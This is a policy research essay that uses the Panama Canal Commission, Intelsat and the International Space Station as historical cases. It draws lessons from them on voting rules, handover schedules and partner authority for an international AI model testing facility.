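The treaty also required the Commission to have an American administrator, its chief executive, and a Panamanian deputy until the end of 1989, and to reverse the nationalities from 1 January 1990. Panama proposed the Panamanian candidate for either post, and the United States appointed him. Gilberto Guardia became the first permanent Panamanian administrator, and Raymond Laverty the first permanent American deputy. New members also took the board's four Panamanian seats that year.

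A Panamanian took over as administrator on schedule, on 1 January 1990, but the United States used its power of appointment to decide which Panamanian it would be. In 1989 the US government refused to accept a nominee of Noriega's government, and the Panamanian deputy, Fernando Manfredo, became acting administrator instead. Guardia got the permanent post later in 1990, after the invasion had removed Noriega. The case therefore doesn't prove that a fixed schedule will survive any dispute.

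Guardia's promotion put him in charge of running the canal, but control stayed largely with the United States. The US president could dismiss him at any time, and most of the votes on the board above him were cast as the Pentagon directed. If the president thought the canal's security was in danger, he could order the administrator to follow the instructions of the American officer in charge of its defence. Panamanians did most of the work, and the United States made the policy. In the terms that Adan and colleagues use for AI evaluations, Panama had come close to execution without design.

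### The dispute over the board's real power

In its 1993 budget law, Congress ordered a study of the Commission's structure, and the Commission hired the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to do it. GAO's *Panama Canal Commission* (1993) reviewed the results. Arthur Andersen found no other body in the US government whose members had to vote as one of them directed. It concluded that this rule undermined the board's authority and accountability. The Defense Department's member had always chaired the board, because he controlled the other American votes.

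Arthur Andersen argued that Congress had gone further than it needed to, since the president could already protect American interests by replacing members. It proposed turning the Commission into a government corporation with a board whose members could vote freely and two nonvoting advisers from other countries. It also warned that Panama was unlikely to keep the existing structure after 1999. The Commission was therefore probably giving Panamanians practice in a system their country would not use.

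GAO agreed with most of this and suggested that Panamanians "shadow" the American board members to prepare to take their seats. The idea was sensible but late, because only six years remained and in 14 years Panamanians had learned to serve as members but not to run the board. GAO opposed weakening the Commission's inspector general, who reported to Congress. It also wanted to know what would replace American rules on hiring and purchasing before anyone dropped them.

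Congress later removed the instruction on voting, which notes to the U.S. Code quote as superseded text. The American majority and chairmanship remained. U.S. House of Representatives hearing records show that the Under Secretary of the Army chaired the board in March 1997, and that the Secretary of the Army chaired it when the Commission presented its last package of legislation before the transfer.

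### Panama's own authority and the handover

Panama needed an institution ready to take over the canal at noon on a fixed date. It had dissolved an earlier Panama Canal Authority by early 1980, which delayed talks on several early disputes. In December 1997 it created a new agency with the same name. The new authority's board first met in February 1998 and held a joint meeting with the Commission's board that July. In September, Alberto Alemán Zubieta, the Commission's administrator, also became the authority's administrator.

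For the Commission's last 16 months, one person led both it and the authority that would replace it. The overlap let Panama make decisions for the period after the handover while the Commission still ran the canal. The authority's board approved its procedure for changing tolls in 1998, and Panama's cabinet approved the new rates in March 1999.

The Commission also cut its costs. Nearly 1,000 employees took payments of up to $25,000 each to leave (Saldarini 1999, *Panama Canal employees jump ship*). Sixty more received formal notices of staff cuts, but all of them kept a job, either in another post or at a different grade. *Pilots warn of growing threat to safety* (Stares 2000) reported that pilots expected many more serious incidents if the Commission went ahead with longer hours and fewer staff after 1999. Some Panamanian and foreign pilots threatened to resign. Panamanians held nearly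 all the canal's jobs by then, and these disputes were no longer mainly between Panama and the United States.

The treaty required the United States to hand over the canal in working order and free of debt. In late 1999 the canal could handle 37 ships a day. Planned spending of $180 million on locomotives and track and $33 million on tugs was meant to raise that to 42. In October 1999 a US Senate committee was still questioning the canal's future. Aleman Zubieta (1999) testified for the Commission in *Testimony of Alberto Aleman Zubieta*, and his American deputy told the committee he was confident of success.

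*Panama-U.S. Relations*, a background report for American policymakers, describes the transition of 31 December 1999 as smooth. Some in the shipping industry had waited to see whether Panama could run the canal. Four years after the transition, Montero, a Spanish maritime researcher, found that the canal was working effectively and efficiently. The Panama Canal Authority reported fewer accidents, which does not support the pilots' warning, although the authority was judging its own record.

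Under the Neutrality Treaty, the United States kept the power to use military force to reopen the canal or restore its operations (Congressional Research Service, 2001). In his January 2025 inaugural address, President Trump said that the United States would take the canal back, and Panama's president rejected the claim. After a handover has settled who runs a facility for 25 years, the former owner may still think it was wrong to leave.

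### What a testing facility could copy

The fixed handover date is the most useful part of the model. The United States wrote the qualification standards for the canal's jobs, so if the handover had depended on Panama being ready, the United States would have judged when to give up its own control. A fixed date took that decision away from the United States and gave both sides a reason to train people. Other triggers are possible, but any that depends on the lead party's opinion of its partners has the same weakness.

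Setting an end date for the majority is also worth copying. The United States could accept the treaty because it kept control for 20 years, and Panama could accept four of the nine seats because everyone knew when the American majority would end. But the founders should write the rules on voting instructions, attendance and the chair into the founding agreement, because two years after Panama signed the treaty, Congress made sure that Panama's four seats could never win a vote against the Pentagon.

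A duty to train staff should set goals for particular jobs. In years when over four-fifths of the canal's total workforce was Panamanian, almost nine-tenths of its pilots were not Panamanian. A testing facility could likewise report that most of its staff came from partner countries while the lead party's people still designed the tests and ran the models. The five-year vacancy forecasts are also worth copying, although a testing facility would struggle to predict vacancies that far ahead.

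Money is a harder problem. Tolls paid for the canal, and the $355.6 million collected in 1990 helped cover its running costs, new equipment and payments to Panama. Developers don't have to bring their models to a testing facility the way ships have to come to a canal. If testing is voluntary, as it is under the American agreements of 2026, companies could stop sending models to the facility even if it passes to its partners on schedule. The founders would need a commitment that the facility will still have access to models after the handover.

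### Where the canal differs

Panama owned the land. The treaty described the United States as operating the canal under rights that Panama granted "as territorial sovereign", and Panama's police, courts and rubbish collectors could make life there easier or harder. That gave Panama a claim to the canal and some leverage while it waited for the handover. Partners in a testing facility on American soil would have neither, because the lead party would also be the host. It could keep the building after the handover date, and the partners would have nothing of their own to withhold.

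The Commission could teach Panamanian engineers everything about the locks without any risk of theft, so training and security rarely conflicted. In a testing facility they would conflict, because teaching people to run the facility could expose model weights to theft, and the lead party could cite that risk every time a handover date approached.

The parties had a stake in the canal's decisions, as companies and governments do when they test their own models. American law put shipping and port interests on the board that proposed the tolls, and trade between the US east coast and Asia made up over a third of the cargo in 1990. But customers could judge the canal's main service without trusting the Commission, because they could see whether a ship got through. Customers cannot check a secret test of a model in that way, so a board controlled by one party would damage a testing facility's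 reputation more than it damaged the canal's.

The canal's technology barely changed over the life of the treaty. A pilot who began training in 1983 could use the same locks for a whole career, so Panama could take 20 years to replace the foreign pilots with little harm. Evaluations of AI models go out of date within months. A testing facility could still fix its handover dates in advance, but they would need to be much closer together, and partners would have to practise on the newest models until they took control.

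## Intelsat, 1964 to 1979

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States began with 61% of the votes, and an American company ran the satellites. Panama knew from the start when it would take over the canal, but the United States' partners in Intelsat had only a promise that the members would renegotiate the arrangement. They still got much of what they wanted. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and by 1979 Intelsat managed the satellites itself.

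### The bargain of 1964

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had built and launched communications satellites, and American officials expected that advantage to fade. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) judged that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system". It also predicted that European governments would ask for assurances about the organisation's final structure, possibly as a condition of letting an American company manage the first version.

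That company was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which Congress had authorized in 1962. It was a private company with shareholders, but the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. Without Comsat, AT&T, the telephone company that carried nearly all American overseas calls, would probably have built the satellites, and they would mostly have linked rich countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a model for building advanced AI jointly. It argues that Washington wanted satellites to serve developing countries too, to win influence there ahead of the Soviet Union.

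European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then accepted that they lacked the technology. Twenty-two of them formed a conference so that they could at least bargain together, and they got joint talks, although Comsat wanted to deal with each one separately. That March, the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, warned in his *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that Comsat's insistence on separate talks had irritated them.

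The Americans kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first negotiations because both would probably have wanted one vote per country. Britain also preferred weighted voting, and its officials took the International Monetary Fund, where members hold unequal numbers of votes, as their model (Slotten 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*). The Americans also insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans, and those three became very important in the voting rules.

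In August 1964 the first governments signed an interim agreement. A second agreement covered money and contracts, and each government could sign it or have its telephone authority do so. Comsat signed it for the United States.

### The arithmetic of the American share

A member's quota set its share of the votes, the ownership and the building costs, which members expected to total $200 million. Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

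In June 1964, the Americans briefed Soviet officials in Geneva. The Soviet officials asked why telephone traffic counted for so much and television for so little, a choice that largely decided who would control the committee. According to a US State Department telegram, the Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

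Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1%, but the official British text, the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists it as 61.0%. The quotas of the 19 countries in its annex add up to exactly 100% only with 61.0%, so someone probably swapped the last two digits.

The slip matters because it changes who had a guaranteed majority. The original quotas of countries that joined later could total no more than 17%, and everyone's quota shrank in proportion to make room. If newcomers took the full 17% at once, the founding members would keep 83% of what they had:

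- 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.63
- 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.88

The United States keeps more than half the votes under the correct figure, 61.0%, but not under 60.1%. Forethought's own figure for the American minimum, 50.5%, is consistent only with 61.0%.

| Members | Votes in August 1964 | Votes if newcomers took 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| 15 European countries | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
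| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

In practice the American share would have stayed slightly above 50.6%, because the ceiling applied to the newcomers' original quotas, and each arrival also shrank the quotas of earlier newcomers. If ten countries had joined one after another with 1.7% each, the United States would have kept about 51.4%. Its share could fall below 50.6% only if it chose to let that happen, for example by declining to pay its part of any costs beyond the first $200 million.

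### Reserved matters and the 60-day rule

The committee that ran Intelsat had to try for unanimity. If it could not reach it, it decided ordinary questions by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone.

Fourteen reserved matters needed the support of members who together held at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member. These matters included the type of satellite, budgets, the price of using the system, large contracts, launches, the quotas of new members and Comsat's pay as manager. The United States held 61 votes, so a decision needed 73.5. The other members held 39 in total, so they could not pass a decision without the United States, and the United States needed some of their votes to pass one.

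Suppose that Britain, France and West Germany opposed a satellite design. Together they had 20.6 votes, which left 18.4 for the Americans to draw on. The Americans needed only 12.5, so the design would pass. If all 15 European countries opposed it, the Americans could add only the 8.5 votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, and the design would fail. Europe could therefore veto a design, but a few defections could defeat the veto. Italy and Switzerland together held 4.2 votes, and if they had sided with the Americans, the Americans would have reached 12.7. This gave the Europeans a strong reason to vote as a bloc.

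Intelsat also had a deadlock rule for some decisions on satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes. Canada had 3.75 votes, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, for a total of 8.5. A united Europe could therefore delay these decisions for two months but not stop them. The Americans still needed help from more than one country, because Britain, their largest partner, had only 8.4 votes.

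The same 8.5 margin applied to attendance. A European boycott could not stop a meeting if Canada, Australia and Japan came. But the Americans could not hold a valid meeting alone, although they later could on the board of the Panama Canal Commission.

Under the treaty, the lower margin applied only to decisions needed for the first satellites and for the basic global coverage that members planned for 1967, although Forethought describes it as covering those four subjects in general. For later improvements the margin stayed at 12.5 however long the argument lasted, so the founders had limited the partners' power to block only on decisions they needed quickly.

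Dilution weakened Europe's position. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they, Canada, Australia and Japan together held 12.5%, in principle enough for the Americans to pass a reserved matter without any European votes. The newcomers would all have had to side with Washington and hold seats on the committee, which was hard for small countries. A seat required a quota of 1.5%, held alone or as a group, and by 1968 thirteen Arab countries had combined to get one. Still, a rule that admits new partners can weaken existing ones even as the lead party's share falls.

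### Comsat as member and manager

The interim agreement named Comsat as Intelsat's manager and contained no procedure for replacing it. Comsat drew up the annual budgets, recommended the type of satellite, evaluated bids, chose most contractors, signed the contracts in its own name and operated the satellites. It also cast 61% of the committee's votes on its own proposals. In the terms used for AI evaluations, Comsat held the infrastructure authority and much of the design authority.

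Comsat had also contracted for the first satellite, Early Bird, before its partners had any vote. Early Bird went into orbit in April 1965. The partners had to accept Comsat's existing contracts and pay their share of what it had already spent.

The agreements did limit Comsat. It needed the committee's approval for every contract above $500,000 and for each launch programme. These were reserved matters, as was its own pay. Committee members could inspect its accounts and, with Comsat's agreement to each choice, pick technicians from the partner countries to help assess designs. Partners had the right to use inventions from jointly funded contracts royalty-free within the system. These provisions gave the partners more than the Panamanian board members got in 1979, because they let outsiders see how the manager reached its recommendations.

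But Comsat also answered to the US government. In a memo released by the National Archives, an American official recommended instructing Comsat to vote against a European proposal on regional satellites. Partners therefore had to wonder whether Comsat's technical advice reflected its judgment as manager, its shareholders' interests or US policy.

The dispute over military use shows how quickly that doubt could spread. In 1964 the Pentagon wanted Comsat to carry its communications on the same satellites as commercial calls. Chayes reported that European governments had called the idea a "political non-starter", and that Sweden and Austria would not join if half the system was reserved for the American military. That summer General James O'Connell, the president's adviser on telecommunications, warned that the plan made American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. Armed forces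 eventually used separate satellite systems for their classified traffic.

It is harder to measure how much this double role damaged trust. The system still worked, and Intelsat covered the whole globe by 1969, five years after the interim agreement. Most of the surviving evidence of European annoyance comes from American officials, who may have misjudged it. The best evidence comes from the renegotiation, when many of the partners wanted an international secretariat to replace Comsat, and American negotiators assumed they would have to make concessions to keep Comsat as manager for another few years.

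### The renegotiation, 1969 to 1971

The interim agreement gave the committee until 1 January 1969 to recommend permanent arrangements. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and members were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970. The permanent arrangements had to protect members' investments and stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. They also had to give all parties a chance to help set general policy, but the interim agreement did not require the American share to fall.

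The agreement also set no penalty for missing the target date. The interim rules stayed in force until something replaced them, so delay suited the United States. Members missed the date by three years, during which Comsat continued to manage the system and the United States kept its majority.

The Americans had opened in October 1967 by proposing to keep Comsat as manager, at least at first, and to require a two-thirds majority for important decisions. Since they expected to hold more than a third of the votes for years, they would have kept their veto. They later suggested that no country should have more than 50% of the votes. In October 1968 the European governments demanded that no single member, and no two or three of the largest together, be able to force or block a decision.

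Doyle, Miller and colleagues at the State Department weighed these demands in *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), a set of papers for the American negotiators. They concluded that the United States could not get a permanent veto and discussed what to ask for in return for giving it up. One suggestion was a promise that Comsat would stay on as manager for a set number of years. They also preferred a rule against vetoes by one or two members to any cut in American votes, because the United States could almost always find two allies on an important matter.

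In the same papers, the officials advised against weighted voting at the conference itself. That choice probably did more for the partners than the promise to renegotiate. Intelsat had 63 members by then, and the officials expected them to resent weighted voting and critics to present it as proof that the United States wanted to dominate the organisation. Their draft rules gave each government one vote and required two-thirds of the delegations to approve the final text. The committee where Comsat held a majority would write a report but would not decide its own future. The Americans also planned to let any member that rejected the new terms sell its share at a fair price.

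The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who attended as an observer at the White House's request, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that the head of the American delegation hoped to finish in one meeting. A preparatory committee narrowed the proposals during 1969, and Japan and Australia put forward a compromise at a second conference in early 1970. A working group turned the compromise into a draft, and a third conference agreed on the text in May 1971, 27 months after the first had opened. Two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973.

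### The rules from 1973

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) set up three main governing bodies. Governments met in the Assembly of Parties, where each had one vote. The Meeting of Signatories brought together the governments and telephone authorities that had invested in the system. The Board of Governors took over the interim committee's work and made most of the decisions. Votes on the Board still depended on members' investment shares, which were based on how much they used the satellites.

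On the board, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, whatever that member's share of the traffic. Any excess went in equal parts to the other governors. Members still had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, an important decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors voted for it, and they held at least two-thirds of the votes; or
- all the governors except three or fewer voted for it, however few votes they held.

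With 40% of the votes, the American governor needed another 26.7%, from at least three other governors, to pass a measure by the two-thirds route. The Americans also needed three allies to block a measure. They could stop the two-thirds route alone, because the other governors had only 60% of the votes, but if they had two or fewer allies, everyone else could overrule them by the second route. Under these rules, Europe got almost exactly what it had demanded in 1968.

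The Americans had hoped to give up their veto and keep their votes, but they lost some of both. Comsat kept the management for a while, and Intelsat's own executive took over in stages by 1979, six years after the agreements took effect and more than 14 years after Comsat's appointment. The result looks like the trade of voting power for time as manager that State Department staff had considered, but their papers date from before the conference and don't show that the two sides agreed to it.

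The new agreement also allowed regional satellite systems, which many Europeans wanted. Members planning one had to consult Intelsat, and the Assembly could recommend for or against it. The agreement did not make clear what would happen if a favourable recommendation failed to get two-thirds of the vote. A US State Department letter to Comsat's president, from the period of the negotiations, describes a dispute over this. The American delegation thought the failed vote counted as a finding against the system. Others read the text as requiring two-thirds for an unfavourable finding as well, in which case the Assembly would have made no finding. This mattered because the United States had given Europe assurances about launching its satellites that depended partly on the Assembly's view.

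A testing facility could easily repeat this mistake. If declaring a model safe takes two-thirds of a board's votes and only 60% are in favor, the founders need to have decided in advance whether the model fails, stays untested or goes ahead.

### Why the United States gave up its majority

The Americans cared most about the early decisions. They wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth and need simpler ground stations than the lower, moving satellites that AT&T favoured. Once the system was built that way, later votes mattered less to them. Forethought concludes that the United States traded long-term influence for speed and early control, and the internal papers of 1964 support this.

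Washington also depended on other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their soil. It also needed radio frequencies, which were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. The partners paid 39% of the initial costs. Gleason, an official at the US telecommunications agency, later told Congress that Intelsat had spread the risks of building a global system (Gleason's testimony).

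Another reason is that everyone expected the American lead to shrink. A lead party that expects to be weaker in five years has reason to sign an interim agreement now and accept a worse one later. One that expects to be stronger can also promise to renegotiate and then use the talks to ask for more. Developers in the United States are still improving their models quickly, so partners in a testing facility shouldn't rely on a promise to renegotiate. They could ask for the lead party's share to fall automatically on a set date unless everyone agrees otherwise, so that delay would hurt the lead party instead of helping it.

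### Whether the committee really agreed

Forethought reports that the interim committee took most of its decisions unanimously. This is plausible, because the agreement required members to try to do so, and the rules on reserved matters gave Comsat a reason to consult early. But unanimous decisions are weak evidence that members agreed, because Comsat could win every ordinary vote and the others had little to gain by forcing a vote they were certain to lose.

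American officials understood this. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* notes that the 1964 conference, which also worked by consensus, needed either unanimity or the silence of the minority. In 1968, after four years of supposedly harmonious decisions, members disagreed about who should manage the system, how many votes the Americans should have and whether there should be only one global system. What members do when they disagree is the better test of a voting rule, but Forethought's account lacks the interim committee's voting records, which would show this.

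Unanimity would be even less informative in a testing facility. If every partner approved every finding while the lead party controlled the models and the computers, an outsider could not tell whether the partners had checked the findings or had given up arguing.

### How far the case applies to AI testing

Unlike model weights, a satellite could not be stolen by copying a file, but some of the knowledge behind it was dangerous because the rockets that launched satellites could also carry nuclear warheads. The agreements therefore shared inventions from joint contracts but excluded everything to do with launchers and launches. The United States kept the most sensitive technology, and its partners still got a working system and some technical knowledge. An AI testing facility could similarly withhold model weights while sharing test designs, scoring methods and results with everyone, although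 partners would still depend on the lead party for access.

Comsat judged its own proposals, much as a government might judge its own companies' models. The partners' best protection was that Comsat could not approve large contracts or its own pay without them. A testing facility would need stronger protections, because its users could not judge its work as easily as callers could judge a phone line or shippers could judge the canal. Its founders should not let the party with the most votes also manage it, even at the start.

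Votes in proportion to use would also work badly. If use meant the number of models a country's companies sent for testing, the United States would probably start with the largest share and have the most influence over tests of its own companies' products. Companies could also increase their government's votes by submitting more models. Votes could instead depend on money, or on the trained staff and tests a partner contributes, which would let a partner increase its share by learning to do the work.

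Intelsat is closer to AI than the canal is in how fast its technology changed. According to a COMSAT chronology, the first satellite of the fourth Intelsat series launched in 1971, six years after Early Bird, so partners had to learn on equipment that kept changing. The interim agreement suited these conditions because it let members start before they knew what the system would look like. But the permanent rules took more than eight years to put in place, and changing the manager took another six. AI models can outgrow a test within months, so an interim agreement for a testing facility would need to last one or two years at most.

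## The International Space Station

The partners in the International Space Station each own the parts they supplied and none has a weighted vote, unlike Intelsat's members, who owned its satellites jointly and fought over votes. NASA, the American space agency, coordinates the whole station and can settle many operating disputes when the partners cannot agree. Its role has no end date, so the station is relevant to how much partners can gain when the lead party never hands over control.

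President Reagan proposed a station in 1984 and invited America's friends and allies to join. Canada, Japan and a group of European governments signed agreements in 1988. In 1993 they and the United States invited Russia, expecting its experience with crewed stations to save money. Fifteen governments signed a new Intergovernmental Agreement on 29 January 1998. The Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, prints the English text in *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). The European governments act as one partner, so there are five in all. Crews have lived aboard since late 2000.

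Under the agreement, NASA has a separate memorandum with each of four partners. Cline, Finarelli and colleagues, who had worked on the project from its early days, wrote around 2002 in *Structuring Future International Cooperation* that the negotiators pictured this design as a wheel, with the United States as the hub, the memoranda as the spokes and the agreement as the rim. NASA could therefore bargain over management with one partner at a time, as Comsat had wanted to do at Intelsat. The partners could form coalitions only over the broader agreement.

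### Owners and their laws

The partners had to decide whether the station was legally one object or several, a dilemma that Zhukov (1999) describes in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station*. They chose several, and each partner registers the modules it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own citizens aboard. If a Japanese astronaut invents something in the American laboratory, patent law treats the invention as made in the United States.

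A country may prosecute its own citizens for crimes on the station. If an American damaged a Russian module, Russia would have to consult the United States first. Russia could then prosecute only if the United States consented or did not promise within 90 days to put the case before its own prosecutors.

A module's legal nationality depends on its registration, not on who built or runs it. Russia built, launched and operated the first module, Zarya, but NASA paid for it and it is registered to the United States.

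Separate ownership also got the negotiators past a dispute about military use. The US Defense Department insisted on being free to use the American modules, while Canada, Europe and Japan wanted an exclusively peaceful station. In side letters, the partners agreed that each would decide what "peaceful purposes" meant in the modules it supplied. Europe can therefore refuse an American military experiment in its laboratory, even in the space it has allotted to NASA, but it cannot deny anyone the station's shared electrical power on the same grounds.

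### When consensus fails

The Multilateral Coordination Board, on which all five partners sit, oversees the station's operation and use. Two panels below it, one for operations and one for research use, decide by consensus and refer deadlocks to the board. The board also aims for consensus, but if it cannot reach one in the time available, its NASA chair may decide, under NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998) with the Russian Space Agency. The four powers that governed Berlin after 1945 needed unanimity and had no such fallback.

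The chair could use this power to approve the yearly plan for running the station, or to choose between two experiments that need the same equipment. The power has limits:

- Disputes that are mainly political, such as whether a use is peaceful, go to consultations between the agencies and then the governments. The chair cannot decide them.
- The chair cannot change rights that the memoranda grant, such as a partner's share of power or crew time.
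- The design of modules has its own procedure. A NASA official chairs the board that controls the station's configuration, but a partner can appeal to a committee that it chairs jointly with NASA.
- A partner that disputes a decision may decline to carry it out on its own modules until consultations end, and the memorandum sets no deadline for ending them.

Russia accepted the rule in its own memorandum, so the chair can formally overrule Russia. The chair could decide that the station should move to a higher orbit, but it could not make Russia fire its engines. NASA has more authority only in an emergency. If the partners have no agreed procedure and no time to reach a consensus, NASA decides how to protect the crew, and the memorandum gives the other partners no right to hold back.

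These limits were added after the rule. Under the memorandum that NASA (1988) signed with the European Space Agency, the chair could already decide when consensus failed, but Europe could hold back only on questions of design, and political disputes were not exempt. NASA was also responsible for the "direction" of operations, a word that the 1998 text replaced with "management and coordination". The 1998 memoranda with the European agency (NASA, 1998) and the Japanese government (NASA, 1998) gave Europe and Japan the same new protections as Russia. Cline and colleagues recall that once Russia had reopened the agreements, the older partners brought their own requests. Europe and Japan probably got better terms because Russia, a stronger newcomer, had made NASA renegotiate.

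The arrangement was tested in 2001, when Russia sold a seat to Dennis Tito, an American businessman, for $20 million. The other four partners objected that he had not finished the training they wanted, that the crew would be too busy, and that the legal preparations were incomplete. NASA chaired the Multilateral Coordination Board and had the support of three partners. But Tito would fly in a Russian spacecraft to a Russian module, and the board consented on 24 April, four days before the launch. The board's *Multilateral Coordination Board (MCB) Meeting of April 24, 2001* (2001) records a unanimous decision. Brown (2001), in *NASA loses bid to stop joyride flight of Dennis Tito*, reported that the board had no options left.

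Russia made some concessions to the objectors, agreeing to limit Tito's access to non-Russian modules and to help write rules for later visitors, which the partners published in January 2002. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), Russian officials still complained that the Americans treated them as second-class citizens.

Cline and colleagues wrote that NASA had hardly ever needed to decide alone. Their account covers only the first years, and three of the four worked for the agencies concerned. It is more persuasive than Intelsat's record of unanimity, though, because a station partner that lost an argument could still refuse to act, which gave NASA a reason to seek real agreement. They also reported that the United States was then cutting the station's capabilities to save money, and that the other partners called the cuts unacceptable. The lead party could change the project through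 its own budget, without using the chair's power, because every partner's obligations depend on the money its government provides.

### Shares, bills and barter

Russia keeps full use of its own modules and the resources they produce. The other four partners share the rest. The percentages cover the power and crew time left after the station's upkeep, and they do not give partners votes.

| Partner | Share of power and research time outside the Russian segment | Use of laboratory space |
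|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76.6% | 97.7% of its own, 46.7% of Europe's and Japan's |
| Japan | 12.8% | 51% of its own |
| Europe | 8.3% | 51% of its own |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese laboratories |

Europe and Japan paid for laboratories and gave up almost half of each. In return they got electricity, cooling and astronauts' time, which their modules could not supply. Canada built the robotic arm that assembled much of the station and received research space in other partners' laboratories.

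The negotiators first valued these contributions in a 1988 formula that gave NASA 20% for the equipment sites on the outside of the station and Canada 3%. It split the remaining 77% equally among the three laboratories, at 25.7% each. Europe and Japan each kept half of their laboratory's portion, or 12.8%, and NASA took the other halves. NASA's total share of the use was therefore 20 + 25.7 + 12.8 + 12.8 = 71.3%. Ten years later Japan still had 12.8%, but Europe had fallen to 8.3% and NASA had risen to 76.6%. The renegotiation that raised NASA's share also limited the authority of its chair.

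A partner's plans for research within its own share are approved automatically unless they conflict with another partner's plans. Japan, for example, needs no other partner's vote to use its 12.8%. It can also sell or trade any part of that share, although a user from outside the partnership needs the consent of all five partners.

The four also pay the common running costs in the same proportions, so Japan owes 12.8% of them. Governments dislike sending cash abroad, so the partners mostly pay in goods and services. Europe paid for the Space Shuttle flight that delivered its Columbus laboratory by having European companies build two connecting modules for NASA. The partners asked only that both sides consider such exchanges fair, and did not try to match their dollar value. Russian prices were hard to compare during the country's move to a market economy, so the negotiators gave up on a formula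 for Russia. They agreed that its contributions would cover its share of the costs, an arrangement they called "keep what you bring".

### Learning by running a module

When Japan joined the station programme, it had never built a facility for astronauts, and Europe had built only a laboratory that flew inside the Shuttle. NASA's 1998 memorandum with the European agency required the agency to run its own control centres and to train other partners' astronauts and ground staff on its equipment. American astronauts therefore went to Europe for training. Since 2008, controllers near Munich have run Columbus, the European laboratory, and controllers in Tsukuba have run Kibo, the Japanese one.

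Europe and Japan also built cargo ships for the station. European engineers adapted theirs into the propulsion module for NASA's Orion spacecraft, which flew around the Moon in 2022, and NASA counted that work towards what Europe owed for the station. Astronauts from Europe, Canada and Japan have all commanded the crew. The ISS Multilateral Coordination Board's *International Space Station Lessons Learned as Applied to Exploration* (2009) called the growth of each partner's ambitions in human spaceflight the most significant result of the project. The agencies were judging their own work, but the laboratories and cargo ships support their conclusion.

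This skill brought little extra authority. The shares depend on the hardware each partner promised in 1998, and NASA still chairs the board. Cline and colleagues suggested that future projects consider partners' growing abilities when dividing costs. For a testing facility, the division of authority matters more. A partner that has learned to run its own tests could earn a larger share of the machines or a turn as chair.

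### The crises of 2014 and 2022

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. It had little choice, because the Shuttle had retired in 2011 and Russia's Soyuz was the only spacecraft that could carry astronauts there. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, threatened that Russia would leave after 2020. Within a year Russia had agreed to stay until 2024.

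Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test, because American companies could now fly crews. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, asked who would stop the station falling to Earth if cooperation ended. Neither side could easily run its half alone, because the station relied mainly on Russian engines to stay in orbit, while the Russian modules drew electricity from American solar panels. Russia had once planned its own power platform but never launched it.

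In March an American astronaut, Mark Vande Hei, came home in a Soyuz as planned. On 15 July the two agencies agreed to exchange seats, so that each country's spacecraft would carry some of the other's astronauts. Eleven days later the new head of the Russian agency said Russia would leave after 2024. The board met that week, with Russia present, to discuss research and operations, according to NASA's *Multilateral Coordination Board Joint Statement*. Russia has since committed to stay until at least 2028 and the other partners until 2030, according to Wikipedia's *Politics of the International Space Station*.

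Dependence explains much of this record but not all of it. Russia had no other station to go to, and leaving would have idled much of its space industry. The station's research also had little military value, so neither government gave up much by continuing. The dependence has since weakened, because American cargo ships can now raise the station's orbit. In their 2009 lessons, the agencies recommended balanced dependence and warned against relying on any single partner for an essential part.

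### Why China stayed outside

China was not among the friends and allies that Reagan invited, and the 1988 agreements contained no procedure for adding partners. Russia's entry required a complete renegotiation, which took about as long as the original negotiation. China expressed interest in joining in 2007. American officials distrusted its space programme, which has close ties to its military, and feared that China would acquire technology that could improve its missiles.

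Congress tightened China's exclusion in 2011 with the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress allows it or, in later versions, the FBI certifies that there is no security risk. Every partner takes part in the station under a bilateral memorandum with NASA, so the law blocks the usual way to join. China built its own station, Tiangong, and has kept crews there since 2021.

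Excluding China at least partly protected American technology, but it also left the United States with no say in how China runs its own station. That lack of influence would matter more in AI testing. Members of a facility without China could test Chinese models whose weights are public, but they would have no agreed way to examine unreleased ones.

### Separate modules for secret models

An AI testing facility could follow the station's design. Each government or company could keep its models on its own secure machines, under its own law, and the others could send tests through an agreed connection. Model weights would never need to move, which would answer part of the lead party's security argument. A guaranteed share of testing time would protect partners better than a few votes on a board.

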